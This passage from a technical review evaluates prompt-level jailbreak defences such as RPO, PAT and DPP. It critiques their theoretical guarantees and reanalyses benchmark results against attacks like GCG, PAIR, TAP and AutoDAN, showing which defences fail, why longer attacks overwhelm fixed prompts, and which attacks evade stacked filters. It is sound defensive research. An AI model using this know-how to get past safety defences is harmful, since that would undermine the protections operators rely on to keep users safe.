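| Proposition 3.3 | Training requests | Unknown | Protection is at least what it was in training, plus the share of requests on which the unknown attacker is stronger |
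| Theorem 3.4 | New requests from the same source | Unknown | A combination of Lemma 3.2 and Proposition 3.3 |

Proposition 3.1 is the easiest to accept. An operator who picks the best available defence always does at least as well as with no defence, provided that "no defence" is one of the options. RPO does not quite meet that condition, because its suffix always has 20 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also put the choice of defence inside the sum, which means choosing the best defence for each request separately. RPO uses one suffix for all requests, and a suffix that helps on most of them can hurt on a few. The proposition therefore describes an ideal version of RPO. It also allows for zero protection, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the attack success rate falls.

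### New requests, same attacker

Lemma 3.2 concerns an operator who built a suffix on 25 requests and wants to know how it will do on the next thousand. Zhou and colleagues bound the chance that training made the suffix look better than it is by a margin of $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\left( \Delta_\tau(X) - \Delta_\tau(P_X) \ge \epsilon \right) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Here $P_X$ is the distribution from which the requests are drawn, and $\Delta_\tau(P_X)$ is the expected protection over that distribution. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can change much. Swapping one of the 25 requests changes the average by at most 1/25, so the average is unlikely to be far from its expected value.

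For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 0.24$$

The inequality only holds for a suffix that somebody fixed before looking at the 25 requests, so it doesn't apply to RPO, which chooses its suffix because it does well on them. If a suffix fixed in advance cut attack success by 60 percentage points on those requests, the operator could be 95% confident that it would cut success by at least 36 points on new ones.

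The difference matters because of the number of suffixes to choose from. Suppose every suffix stopped an attack on exactly half of all requests. A suffix fixed in advance would stop it on all 25 training requests with probability $0.5^{25}$, or about one in 34 million. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, roughly $10^{90}$. If their results were independent, more than $10^{82}$ of them would stop the attack on all 25 requests. If a search found one of these, the measured protection on the training requests would be complete, but the suffix would still fail on half of new requests.

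The usual remedy is a union bound. It asks for a margin wide enough to hold for every possible suffix at once, so that it also holds for whichever one the search selects. To get it, divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the suffixes:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(32{,}000^{20}) + \ln 20}{2 \times 25}} = \sqrt{\frac{207.5 + 3.0}{50}} \approx 2.05$$

An attack success rate lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 2.05 does not exclude any possible rate. The operator would need at least 106 requests to bring the margin below 1, and about 10,500 to reduce it to 0.1.

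The calculation counts every possible suffix, although RPO tests only 32,000 candidates in a whole run, because the requests determine which candidates the search reaches and nobody can list them in advance. Counting only those 32,000 would still give a margin of 0.52.

An empty bound leaves open whether RPO overfits. The suffixes are far from independent, and there may be a good reason why one that works on 25 requests would also work on others. Optimising an RPO suffix took about an eighth as much computation as optimising a GCG attack suffix. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their view that the RPO suffix draws on an existing tendency to refuse. If they are right, the search has not had to fit the peculiarities of 25 sentences. But a proof would have to include that mechanism, and theirs does not.

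Testing the finished suffix on requests that the search never used restores the narrow margin. The suffix does not depend on these new requests, so the original inequality applies, and 100 of them give a margin of about 0.12. They must be drawn at random from the same source as the requests the operator cares about.

None of this helps with a new attack family. With a million training requests, even the union bound would give a margin of about 0.01, but only for the attacks that the experimenters ran on those requests. Learning about another family requires a different kind of data or an assumption that connects the new attack to the old ones.

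### An unknown attacker

Theorem 3.4 is supposed to make that connection. Let $p$ be the probability that the unknown attacker $\zeta$ is stronger than the training attacker $\tau$ on a random request, in the sense that it forces a lower reward. Zhou and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_\zeta(P_X) \ge \Delta_\tau(X) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + np$$

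The square root is the margin from Lemma 3.2, with the same problem about chosen suffixes. The last term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed protection rises as the unknown attacker gets stronger. One would expect the opposite, and Zhou and colleagues write under the theorem that protection may degrade more when $p$ is high. The plus sign is more than a misprint in one line, because the version prepared for the NeurIPS 2024 conference has it in both Proposition 3.3 and Theorem 3.4 and derives it in the appendix proof.

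The sign comes from how they define protection against an unknown attacker. Consider one request, with invented rewards:

| | Training attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With suffix | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The suffix raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.9 under the training attack but leaves it at 0.2 under the new one, so its protection against the new attack is zero. Zhou and colleagues define that protection as the reward with the suffix under the *training* attack minus the reward without it under the *new* attack, which gives $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. This calculation omits the defended model's reward under the new attack. A stronger new attack also makes the defence look better, because it lowers the undefended reward that is subtracted.

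The size of the term is also wrong. Proposition 3.3 adds the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger. The expected value of that share is $p$, but the proof of the theorem gives it as $np$. With 25 requests, $np$ exceeds 1 whenever $p$ exceeds 0.04. If the new attacker were stronger on one request in five, the theorem would add 5 to the protection, implying a fall of several hundred percentage points in a rate that cannot exceed 100%.

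Replacing $np$ with $p$ would not fix the result, because the last step in the proof of Proposition 3.3 can fail even under the paper's definition. That step counts the requests on which the new attacker is stronger but ignores those on which it is weaker. For example, with two requests, the training attack might get a reward of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while the new attack gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The differences cancel out, so the paper's measure gives the same protection against both attackers, but under the proposition, protection against the new one would be higher by a half.

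A correct version is easy to write down. Let $g(x,d)$ be the amount by which the new attack beats the training attack *on the defended model*. Then

$$r_\zeta(x,d) = r_\tau(x,d) - g(x,d)$$

The new attacker's strength now enters with a minus sign. If the training attacker had already searched every prompt that the new attacker can produce, $g$ could not be positive, and a suffix that held in training would also hold against the new attacker. Otherwise, nothing in RPO's objective limits $g$. Comparing the two attacks on the undefended model doesn't limit $g$ either, because a suffix might stop the stronger attack but have no effect on the weaker one.

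So the four results do not establish that RPO protects against unknown attacks. It may still do so, but experiments would have to show it.

### Longer attacks against a fixed prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that, if the model satisfies certain assumptions, no fixed defensive prompt can withstand an attacker who is able to write a long enough prompt.

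They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved ($P_+$) and one badly behaved ($P_-$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small in a well-aligned model. Each piece of text in the input then works as evidence about which source is writing. If a passage $s$ is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, the odds shift towards the bad source:

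$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose that the bad source starts with odds of one in a million and that each sentence of the attack is $e^5$ (about 148) times as probable under the bad source as under the good one. Three such sentences multiply the odds by more than three million, making the bad source the more likely author. If the operator puts one sentence in front that favours the good source by the same factor, the attacker needs about one more sentence to cancel it. The operator can always add more sentences, but the attacker writes second and can add enough to cancel them.

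Wolf and colleagues prove a general form of this. They assume that sentences sampled from the bad source each raise the log-odds of that source by at least $\beta$ on average, and that the bad source remains bad on average after any text. Then for any $\alpha$ above zero, there is an attack that pushes the model's behaviour as close as desired to that of the bad source, and its length grows only with $\log(1/\alpha)$. Alignment training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds a fixed number of sentences to the attack.

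Their second theorem adds an aligning prompt $s_0$ in front of the attack. It needs three further assumptions: aligning text favours the good source by no more than about $\beta'$ per sentence, the evidence varies from its average by a limited amount $\sigma$, and a bad sentence is always more probable under the bad source. The guaranteed length of the attack, counted in sentences, then rises by roughly

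$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta'/\beta$ at 1.5 and $\sigma/\beta$ at 0.35 on one behaviour. With $\delta = 0.1$, an aligning prompt of one sentence adds about 3.6 sentences to the guaranteed attack, one of five sentences adds 11, and one of ten adds 19.5. These are upper bounds. They show that an attack of that length exists, and a much shorter one may exist too, so an operator cannot treat the formula as a safe limit on the length of messages.

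In their experiment, the attack was indeed shorter. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy of the model to behave badly and sampled sentences from the copy. About three of these sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly, and a default aligning prompt raised this by about one sentence.

### How far the mixture model applies

The theorems assume that a language model is a mixture of two components, that the components stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and that the bad one keeps behaving badly. The first assumption is much weaker than the other two because, as Wolf and colleagues point out, one can always sort the sources of the training data into two groups and write the model as their weighted sum.

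These conditions fail for a model that, after any run of harmful sentences, still has a good chance of stopping and refusing, so the proof does not apply to it. The refusal must come from one of the two sources. If it comes from the bad source, that source does not stay bad. If it comes from the good source, that source still has substantial weight after a long harmful passage, so the passage was not strong evidence against it. Whether real models recover like this is an empirical question. After the attack, Llama-2-13B-Chat gave a mixture of bad answers and answers that tried to avoid the behaviour, which does not fully match either a model that recovers or one that stays bad.

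The experiment also differs from jailbreaking in the behaviours it tested, which were "agreeableness" and anti-immigration views, taken from a collection of statements that a model might endorse. Llama-2 could be easier to prompt into a disagreeable tone than into giving dangerous instructions. Wolf and colleagues score one sentence at a time and acknowledge that longer answers would need a different score. They also describe their mixture as one of several possible models.

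The second theorem's formula for the length of the attack does not apply to optimised defences such as PAT. The theorem treats the aligning prompt as a random sample from the well-behaved source, and its guarantee allows for exceptional samples with probability $\delta$. PAT searches for exactly such an exception, a prefix with far more influence per token than ordinary well-behaved text. RPO and DPP also violate the theorem's assumption that the attacker has the last word, because they put their text after the user's message.

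The qualitative conclusion, that a long enough attack will succeed, is harder to avoid. In the mixture model, any fixed prefix that the bad source could have written shifts the odds by a finite amount. If each further sentence of the attack shifts them back by at least $\beta$ on average, enough sentences will outweigh the prefix. To prevent this, an operator has to limit message length or use a model for which the assumptions are false.

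### Can any change to the input be complete?

More recent theory drops the mixture and treats the defence as a mapping from prompts to prompts. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a mapping cannot have all three of these properties: continuity (similar prompts stay similar), utility preservation (safe prompts pass through unchanged) and completeness (every result is strictly safe).

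A number line can illustrate the proof. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with a harm score equal to the number itself, and call a prompt safe if its score is strictly below 0.5. The defence must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. By continuity it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, even though 0.5 is not safe. The same argument applies to any connected space of prompts (one that is all in one piece) that contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

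A prompt exactly on the threshold is not a serious problem, but Bhatt and colleagues prove a more worrying result under a further assumption. If the harm score rises faster in some direction than the defence can pull it down, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe. They tested three models, found prompts above the threshold in two of them, and report that the assumption held in both. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This makes an error in the deduction unlikely, but it does not show that the assumptions describe real defences.

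Some of the theorem's assumptions fit defensive prefixes and suffixes badly. These defences add text to every prompt, including safe ones, which violates utility preservation. Bhatt and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the defence change a safe prompt's harm score by up to $\epsilon$. Some prompt on the threshold $t$ then keeps a score of at least $t - \epsilon$. But a safety reminder is meant to lower harm scores, and it can do so on safe prompts without making the answers less useful. If it lowers them by a lot, $\epsilon$ is large, and the theorem does not rule out a defence that brings every prompt well below the threshold.

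Text is also made of separate tokens, so it has no natural notion of continuity. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove that a complete defence must map some different prompts to the same result and so lose information. A mapping that keeps all prompts distinct and stays within the same finite set only shuffles them, so some prompt is always mapped to each unsafe one. Adding a suffix also keeps prompts distinct, but it produces longer inputs that end in the operator's text. There may be no unsafe inputs with that ending, so the counting argument leaves open whether a perfect suffix exists.

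Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover retraining, output filters or systems that reject some prompts outright. *The Defense Trilemma* therefore gives reason to doubt claims that rewriting the input could solve the whole problem, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular suffix.

Some developers now make more limited claims. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that transforms the user's prompt according to a rule, and distinguishes between attackers who don't know that a defence exists, attackers who know that it exists, and attackers who know the rule itself. It does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule and can optimise against it, and lists this as a central limitation. Its experiments are static tests, so they cover only the attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

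## Tests on attack families left out of training

RPO, PAT and DPP have all been tested on attacks that were not used to build them, and their developers report that the protection extends to these attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RPO is "universally effective" against harmful queries, whatever the attack. Their HarmBench test is the most informative of the three because it compares attacks from inside and outside the training set on the same requests and models.

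### RPO on HarmBench

Zhou and colleagues tested the RPO suffix against the six text attacks that succeed most often on HarmBench. The suffix's training had included two of them, GCG and PAIR, but not the other four: TAP, the genetic AutoDAN by Liu and colleagues, a few-shot attack and a persuasion attack. In the few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts after seeing examples of promising ones. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, and the test uses the five most effective ones.

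The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, without the suffix and then with it:

| Attack | In training | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 65.6 → 18 | 31.9 → 6.7 | 42.6 → 9.3 | 22.3 → 9.0 |
| PAIR | Yes | 50.3 → 32.5 | 9.4 → 5.0 | 36.3 → 29.4 | 33.8 → 31.2 |
| TAP | No | 53.6 → 37.2 | 9.1 → 7.8 | 38.9 → 33.0 | 37.6 → 35.8 |
| AutoDAN | No | 65.9 → 59.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.5 → 3.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
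| Few-shot | No | 32.2 → 13.0 | 5.0 → 0.0 | 27.6 → 25.9 | 9.3 → 7.0 |
| Persuasion | No | 20.1 → 17.7 | 2.7 → 0.0 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 11.6 → 10.9 |

(The 18 for GCG on Vicuna follows from the average of 29.6% over all six attacks.)

The suffix lowers every success rate that was above zero, so it has some effect on attacks it wasn't trained on, but the effect is often tiny. On GPT-4, it lowers TAP's success rate by 1.8 percentage points, or about seven of HarmBench's 400 text requests, and TAP still succeeds more than a third of the time.

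Zhou and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of 18 points on Vicuna, 6.6 on Llama-2, 8.7 on GPT-3.5 and 3.5 on GPT-4. GCG accounts for more than 60% of the fall on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without it, average success falls from 18.6% to 17.0% on GPT-4 and from 24.1% to 20.3% on GPT-3.5. GCG strings are the easiest prompts to disrupt. On JailbreakBench, every defence that Zhou and colleagues tried, including a filter that only detects gibberish, cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 58% to 4% or less.

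Whether an attack was in the training set is a poor guide to how well the suffix stops it. PAIR was in the set and TAP was not, but both use a language model to rewrite the request, and the suffix removes similar shares of their successes. On Vicuna it removes 35% of PAIR's successes and 31% of TAP's, and on GPT-4 it removes 8% and 5%. The Vicuna results could count as good generalisation from PAIR to TAP, but on GPT-4 the suffix gives hardly any protection against PAIR that could generalise.

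RPO's training included the most popular handcrafted template from Jailbreak Chat, but its suffix only reduced that template's success rate against Vicuna on JailbreakBench from 79% to 70%. On HarmBench, the suffix also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, which starts its search from handcrafted templates, by a similar proportion, about a tenth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna responds poorly to the suffix because it had little safety training. That cannot fully explain the results, because the same suffix on the same model stopped every GCG prompt on JailbreakBench. The suffix seems to work well against token strings and badly against long role-play prompts, whether or not its training included them.

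### PAIR on two benchmarks

In RPO's best-known result, its suffix cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench. On HarmBench, the same suffix reduced it only from 33.8% to 31.2%. PAIR was in the training set, so an unfamiliar attack family cannot explain the difference between the benchmarks. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the requests, the attack prompts and the judge.

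Zhou and colleagues point to the requests as well as the attacks, because HarmBench includes copyright requests and requests with an accompanying text, which RPO's training set lacked. A short calculation shows how much this explanation would have to carry. On JailbreakBench the suffix removed 88% of PAIR's successes. Suppose that it did equally well on the familiar kinds of request in HarmBench and had no effect on the new kinds. If the new kinds made up a share $s$ of PAIR's successes on undefended GPT-4, the overall reduction would be

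$$0.88\,(1-s) = \frac{33.8-31.2}{33.8} \approx 0.077, \qquad s \approx 0.91$$

More than 90% of PAIR's successes would therefore have to come from copyright and context requests. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the prompts and the judge account for a good part of the gap.

The tests differ in both their attack prompts and their judges. Zhou and colleagues used each benchmark's existing test cases and jailbreak prompts, and the two collections are not equally strong. On JailbreakBench, GCG jailbroke undefended Llama-2-7B on 2% of requests and GPT-4 on 1%, compared with 32% and 22% on HarmBench. JailbreakBench responses were judged by Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to flag unsafe text, while HarmBench used its own judge.

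To find out which of the three differences matters, an experimenter would have to change one and hold the other two fixed, for example by using a single judge for both sets of PAIR prompts. The two results show only that the 6% figure does not hold for GPT-4 with an RPO suffix in general. An operator who read only the JailbreakBench result would expect the suffix to stop almost nine in ten successful PAIR attacks, but on HarmBench it stopped one in thirteen.

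### PAT against fluent attacks

PAT was trained only on GCG-style strings, so PAIR and TAP should be a harder test for it than for RPO. Mo and colleagues nevertheless report some of the lowest attack success rates in the literature. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for PAT and two other defences from the same experiment. In-Context Defense here uses a single example of the model refusing a request. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes a tenth of the characters in each, and combines the model's answers. ICA, the in-context attack, shows the model examples of compliance.

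| Model and defence | GCG | AutoDAN | ICA | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, none | 92 | 72 | 56 | 79 | 55 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAT | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vicuna-7B, In-Context Defense | 12 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 14 |
| Vicuna-7B, SmoothLLM | 0 | 66 | 4 | 34 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B, none | 36 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 47 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B, In-Context Defense | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
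| Llama-2-7B, SmoothLLM | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

PAT and RPO were tested on two different attacks called AutoDAN, so their results are not directly comparable. PAT cut the attack success rate from 72% to 5%, and RPO cut it from 65.9% to 59.5%. RPO was tested on the genetic AutoDAN, while Mo and colleagues tested PAT on the gradient-based AutoDAN by Zhu and colleagues. PAT's was the less demanding test of generalisation, because the gradient-based attack is related to GCG, which PAT trained on.

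PAIR and TAP are better evidence, provided that they had a fair chance against the prefix. Mo and colleagues say that attackers had no access to the defence before the later adaptive tests. This could mean that PAIR and TAP ran without access to the prefix but received answers from the protected model, or that they ran on the undefended model and Mo and colleagues replayed the finished prompts on the protected one.

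The results are more consistent with replaying old attack prompts than with running the attacks again on the protected model. Adding a perplexity filter as the only defence left PAIR's success at exactly 79% on Vicuna and 60% on Llama-2, and TAP's at exactly 55% and 47%. Both attacks depend considerably on chance, so new runs would rarely reproduce all four figures to the percentage point. When Mo and colleagues gave the attackers the defence, PAIR's success on Vicuna rose from 1% to 21% and TAP's from 2% to 18%, a much larger change than one would expect if both attacks had already been querying the protected model.

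If these are static results, the Llama-2 figures are almost no evidence of what PAT learned. SmoothLLM contains no information about jailbreaks, yet its random typos cut PAIR's success rate from 60% to 1% and TAP's from 47% to 3%. Prompts this fragile are easy to block, so PAT's 1% on each attack is unremarkable. The Vicuna results are more useful. SmoothLLM left PAIR at 34% and In-Context Defense left it at 28%, while PAT reduced it to 1%, so the PAT prefix has an effect on that model beyond that of random typos or one example of a refusal.

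One baseline in the Vicuna experiment looks wrong. With the text that Mo and colleagues call Self-Reminder, each of the five attacks has the same success rate as with no defence. Adding a paragraph to the input almost always changes a few answers, and on Llama-2 the same text cut PAIR's success rate from 60% to 4%. The Vicuna row may be a recording error, so it is weak evidence that handwritten prompts do nothing for weaker models.

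#### Closed models and old tricks

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mo and colleagues reused a prefix built on two Vicuna models. On GPT-4, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 34% to 2% and TAP's from 20% to 2%. In RPO's HarmBench test, PAIR started at almost the same rate but stayed above 31%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Mo and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each PAIR and TAP answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. A prefix that turned complete harmful answers into slightly hedged ones would therefore score as well as one that made the model refuse.

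Some successful attacks in this test involve little harm. In one example from Mo and colleagues, the original request was apparently for false information about a deadly disease. PAIR turned it into a request for a podcast about an invented illness, and ChatGPT wrote a fantasy about time loops that ended with a reminder that it was fiction. With the prefix, the model declined and offered to write something more clearly labelled as fiction.

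Mo and colleagues also tested the prefix on the closed models against five handcrafted attacks that weren't used in training. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of Base64 requests from 32% to 2% and that of Bengali requests from 13% to zero. Mo and colleagues suspect that the prefix carries over to other languages because it is gibberish rather than English. That may be so, but gibberish can't be necessary, because the two English-language defences in the same test cut the Bengali rate to 3% and 4%. PAT has its clearest advantage on Base64, where the English defences left success rates of 27% and 13%.

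### DPP, which trained on no jailbreaks

DPP is an extreme case, because it apparently met no jailbreaks in training. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Xiong and colleagues measured for six kinds of replayed attack prompt, including the genetic AutoDAN. The three runs on Llama-2 started from different prototypes:

| Model and defence | Base64 | ICA | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
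|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, none | 99 | 69 | 64 | 55 | 10 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B, RPO | 0 | 42 | 28 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Self-Reminder | 3 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPP run 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPP run 2 | 0 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPP run 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 99 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, DPP | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

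DPP and Self-Reminder both defend against GCG better than RPO does, although only RPO was trained on GCG. Self-Reminder is just one handwritten sentence in this experiment. Training on an attack is therefore neither necessary nor much of an advantage against replayed prompts. The success of a single sentence also suggests that many of the replayed prompts were easy to disrupt.

The three runs differ about as much as some of the methods do. The in-context attack succeeded on none of the requests against the first suffix and 17% against the second, while AutoDAN succeeded on 10% against the first and 1% against the second. Because each run produces a different suffix, anyone who builds a single DPP suffix cannot tell in advance which attacks it will handle badly.

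The Base64 column is also doubtful. In a large comparison of attacks, *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of only 11% for Base64 on undefended Llama-2-7B, against 99% here. Asking their questions in plain English worked more often, 31% of the time. A model of this size mostly fails to decode the text and produces something irrelevant, which Xiong and colleagues' keyword judge counts as a success. The drop from 99% to 1% therefore probably means that apologies replaced confused answers, with few harmful answers before or after.

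Xiong and colleagues also tested DPP on requests from JailbreakBench, to see whether it works beyond AdvBench. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 1%, the same as with Goal Prioritization. On Llama-2, the prompts rarely worked even without a defence, so the test could not distinguish the defences. They describe the Mistral result as generalisation to unforeseen attacks, but they introduce the test as one of new *queries*. They abbreviate the dataset as JBC, which is Zhou and colleagues' label for the handcrafted template from Jailbreak Chat. If they used that template, both the requests and the attack were new to DPP, but the attack was one of the oldest and most widely known. The JBC prompts succeeded against undefended Mistral less than half as often as any of the six attacks in the table.

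### What an attack loses when someone replays it

The weakness of static tests is measurable even without a defence. Chu and colleagues ran attacks directly on nine models, then sent the prompts made for Vicuna to the other eight. PAIR succeeded 63% of the time on average when run directly on those eight models. Its Vicuna prompts succeeded 40% of the time, the same rate as the plain questions with no attack. TAP's success rate fell less, from 64% when run directly to 54% when replayed.

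A model with a defensive prefix resembles its undefended version much more than GPT-4 resembles Vicuna, so an attack replayed against it should lose less of its effectiveness. It will still lose some, even if the added text has nothing to do with safety. An experimenter could measure this loss by adding neutral text of the same length, such as a sentence about the weather, and comparing the result with the defence's. None of the static tests above includes such a control. SmoothLLM's result on Llama-2 comes closest, and suggests that the loss can be large.

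Replayed prompts can succeed less often than plain questions. Chu and colleagues found that the well-known template that RPO used in training never succeeded on Llama-3 or Llama-3.1, although both models answered 39% of the plain questions. The template itself apparently triggers refusals. Any defence on these models would therefore get a perfect score on a test that relied on it.

### Overfitting to requests, refusals and models

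A defence can also overfit to things other than the attack. The most obvious is the list of harmful requests. PAT and DPP take both training and test requests from AdvBench, which is highly repetitive. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs among its roughly 500 entries. If an experimenter draws 25 training requests at random, the chance of including at least one about bombs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{25}{500}\right)^{24} \approx 0.71$$

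The remaining bomb requests in the test are then near-copies of a training example. This also affects baselines, because the only example refusal that Mo and colleagues gave In-Context Defense was a response to a request for bomb-making instructions.

Some of DPP's test requests may also have been in its training set. If its 100 training requests were a random sample of AdvBench, about 20 of them would also be among the benchmark's first 100, which Xiong and colleagues used for most of their tests. This is less of a concern for RPO, which Zhou and colleagues trained on AdvBench and tested on two other benchmarks. Their results on HarmBench are also the weakest of the three, as one would expect if testing on AdvBench makes a defence look better than it is.

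DPP uses Llama-2's refusals as optimisation targets even when it protects Mistral, and these refusals tend to contain the stock phrases that a keyword judge matches. Scoring by the same phrases measures how well the optimisation worked, and only indirectly whether the answers are safe. Mo and colleagues' results on GCG, AutoDAN and ICA have the same problem because they were also scored by phrases. Their list includes "Hello" and "It seems", so an answer that happens to contain either one could count as a refusal.

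Overfitting to the model is easier to see. Mo and colleagues built PAT prefixes on four open models and tested each prefix on all four. Attacks succeeded least often when a prefix was used on the model it was built on, but every prefix gave some protection on every model. One built on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 2%. Prefixes transferred best between Llama-2 and Llama-3, which probably share much of their design and training data.

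An RPO suffix can fail even when it was built on the model it protects. The Starling-7B suffix left GCG's success rate at 78%, and in tests by Xiong and colleagues it reduced that of the genetic attack AutoDAN only from 99% to 98%. On Llama-2, the corresponding suffix cut AutoDAN's success rate from 64% to 28%. This is what one would expect if the suffix only strengthens refusals that a model has already learned.

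Finally, the name of an attack does not fix its strength. These are the success rates that different experimenters report for PAIR on the same undefended model, Llama-2-7B:

| Experiment | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|
| RPO, JailbreakBench | 4% |
| RPO, HarmBench | 9% |
| DPP | 10% |
| JailbreakRadar | 48% |
| PAT | 60% |

The choice of attacker model probably explains some of the difference in PAIR's reported success rates. Mo and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the prompts, while Zhou and colleagues list Mixtral, a weaker open model. The 48% figure also includes mild questions that Llama-2 tends to answer anyway. A defence that brings PAIR "down to 4%" on Llama-2 could have cut its success rate by more than half, by more than nine-tenths, or not at all, depending on which paper's baseline is used.

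### An independent comparison

Developers choose which attacks to test their own defence against, so a comparison by researchers with no defence to promote is useful. Chu and colleagues collected 17 attacks and wrote 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. They tested eight defences on nine models. The newest model was DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, so the results don't cover current systems. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on three separate criteria, a method that agreed more closely with human annotators than phrase matching or a simple verdict from a model.

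Self-Reminder is the only prompt-level defence among the eight. The others are filters, most of them trained classifiers. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks, averaged over the models each attack applies to:

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted template | 62% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 70% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
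| GCG | 57% | 51% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 57% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 55% | 57% | 36% |

Self-Reminder lowers the success rate of every attack by 3 to 9 points. It shows no sign of overfitting to an attack family, as expected, since nobody optimised its text against attacks, but it gives little protection against any of them. A reminder had a much larger effect in tests by Xiong and colleagues, where it cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2 from 64% to zero. The gap could be due to the models, questions, judges or wording, which all differ between the two sets of tests.

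Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, shows the opposite pattern. It catches every attack that starts from a handcrafted template, including AutoDAN, but almost none from PAIR or TAP. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from the same few templates produce similar prompts, while PAIR and TAP produce varied, natural ones. Prompt-Guard is not a prompt-level defence, but the result shows that a defence's success can depend almost entirely on the attack family.

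The successes that remain for PAIR and TAP, 16% and 19% in the last column, may consist largely of questions that the models would have answered anyway and that no filter flags as dangerous. Even without an attack, the nine models answered 42% of the forbidden questions on average. They answered 94% of the questions about failing to disclose the use of AI and 86% of those about political campaigning, but 3% of those about illegal activities. Chu and colleagues do not break down the combined result by category, so it is unclear how often PAIR or TAP would obtain seriously harmful material through all eight defences.

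### Training on more attacks or adding more defences

Zhou and colleagues propose two remedies for incomplete protection: optimise the defence on a greater variety of attacks, and combine several defences.

RPO's results suggest that adding more attack families to training may help less than expected. Its training set already covered a wider range than PAT's, with token strings, rewriting by a language model and a handcrafted template. The trained suffix stopped the strings but did little against the handcrafted template on Vicuna, or against PAIR on GPT-4 outside JailbreakBench. The search minimises a total loss, so adding a family to the training set does not guarantee protection against it. For each request, RPO also trains on only one attack at a time, the one with the lowest adversarial loss, so a new family would influence the suffix only where its loss was lowest. More variety would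 also help little unless the operator built the suffix on a model vulnerable to the attacks, which Llama-2 mostly was not.

For the second remedy, the figures from Chu and colleagues allow a rough check. Suppose that the eight defences failed independently of each other. Each would then let through the same fraction of successful attacks whether it worked alone or with the others. For an attack with success rate $a$ when undefended and $a_i$ under defence $i$ alone, the rate with all eight would be

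$$a \times \frac{a_1}{a} \times \frac{a_2}{a} \times \dots \times \frac{a_8}{a}$$

This gives about 5% for PAIR and 9% for TAP, but the measured rates were two to three times as high, at 16% and 19%. The defences therefore tend to fail on the same prompts, and each one added to the stack contributes less than its individual result suggests.

The mild questions probably explain part of this, because they contain little that a filter should block. But the prompts from PAIR and TAP also lack the features that several of the defences detect, such as high perplexity or a familiar template. Combining such defences does little to stop the attacks that all of them miss. An operator who wants to combine a defensive prefix with a filter should choose two that fail on different prompts, and can only find such a pair by testing them together.

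## How a hidden defensive prompt is detected, overridden or reframed

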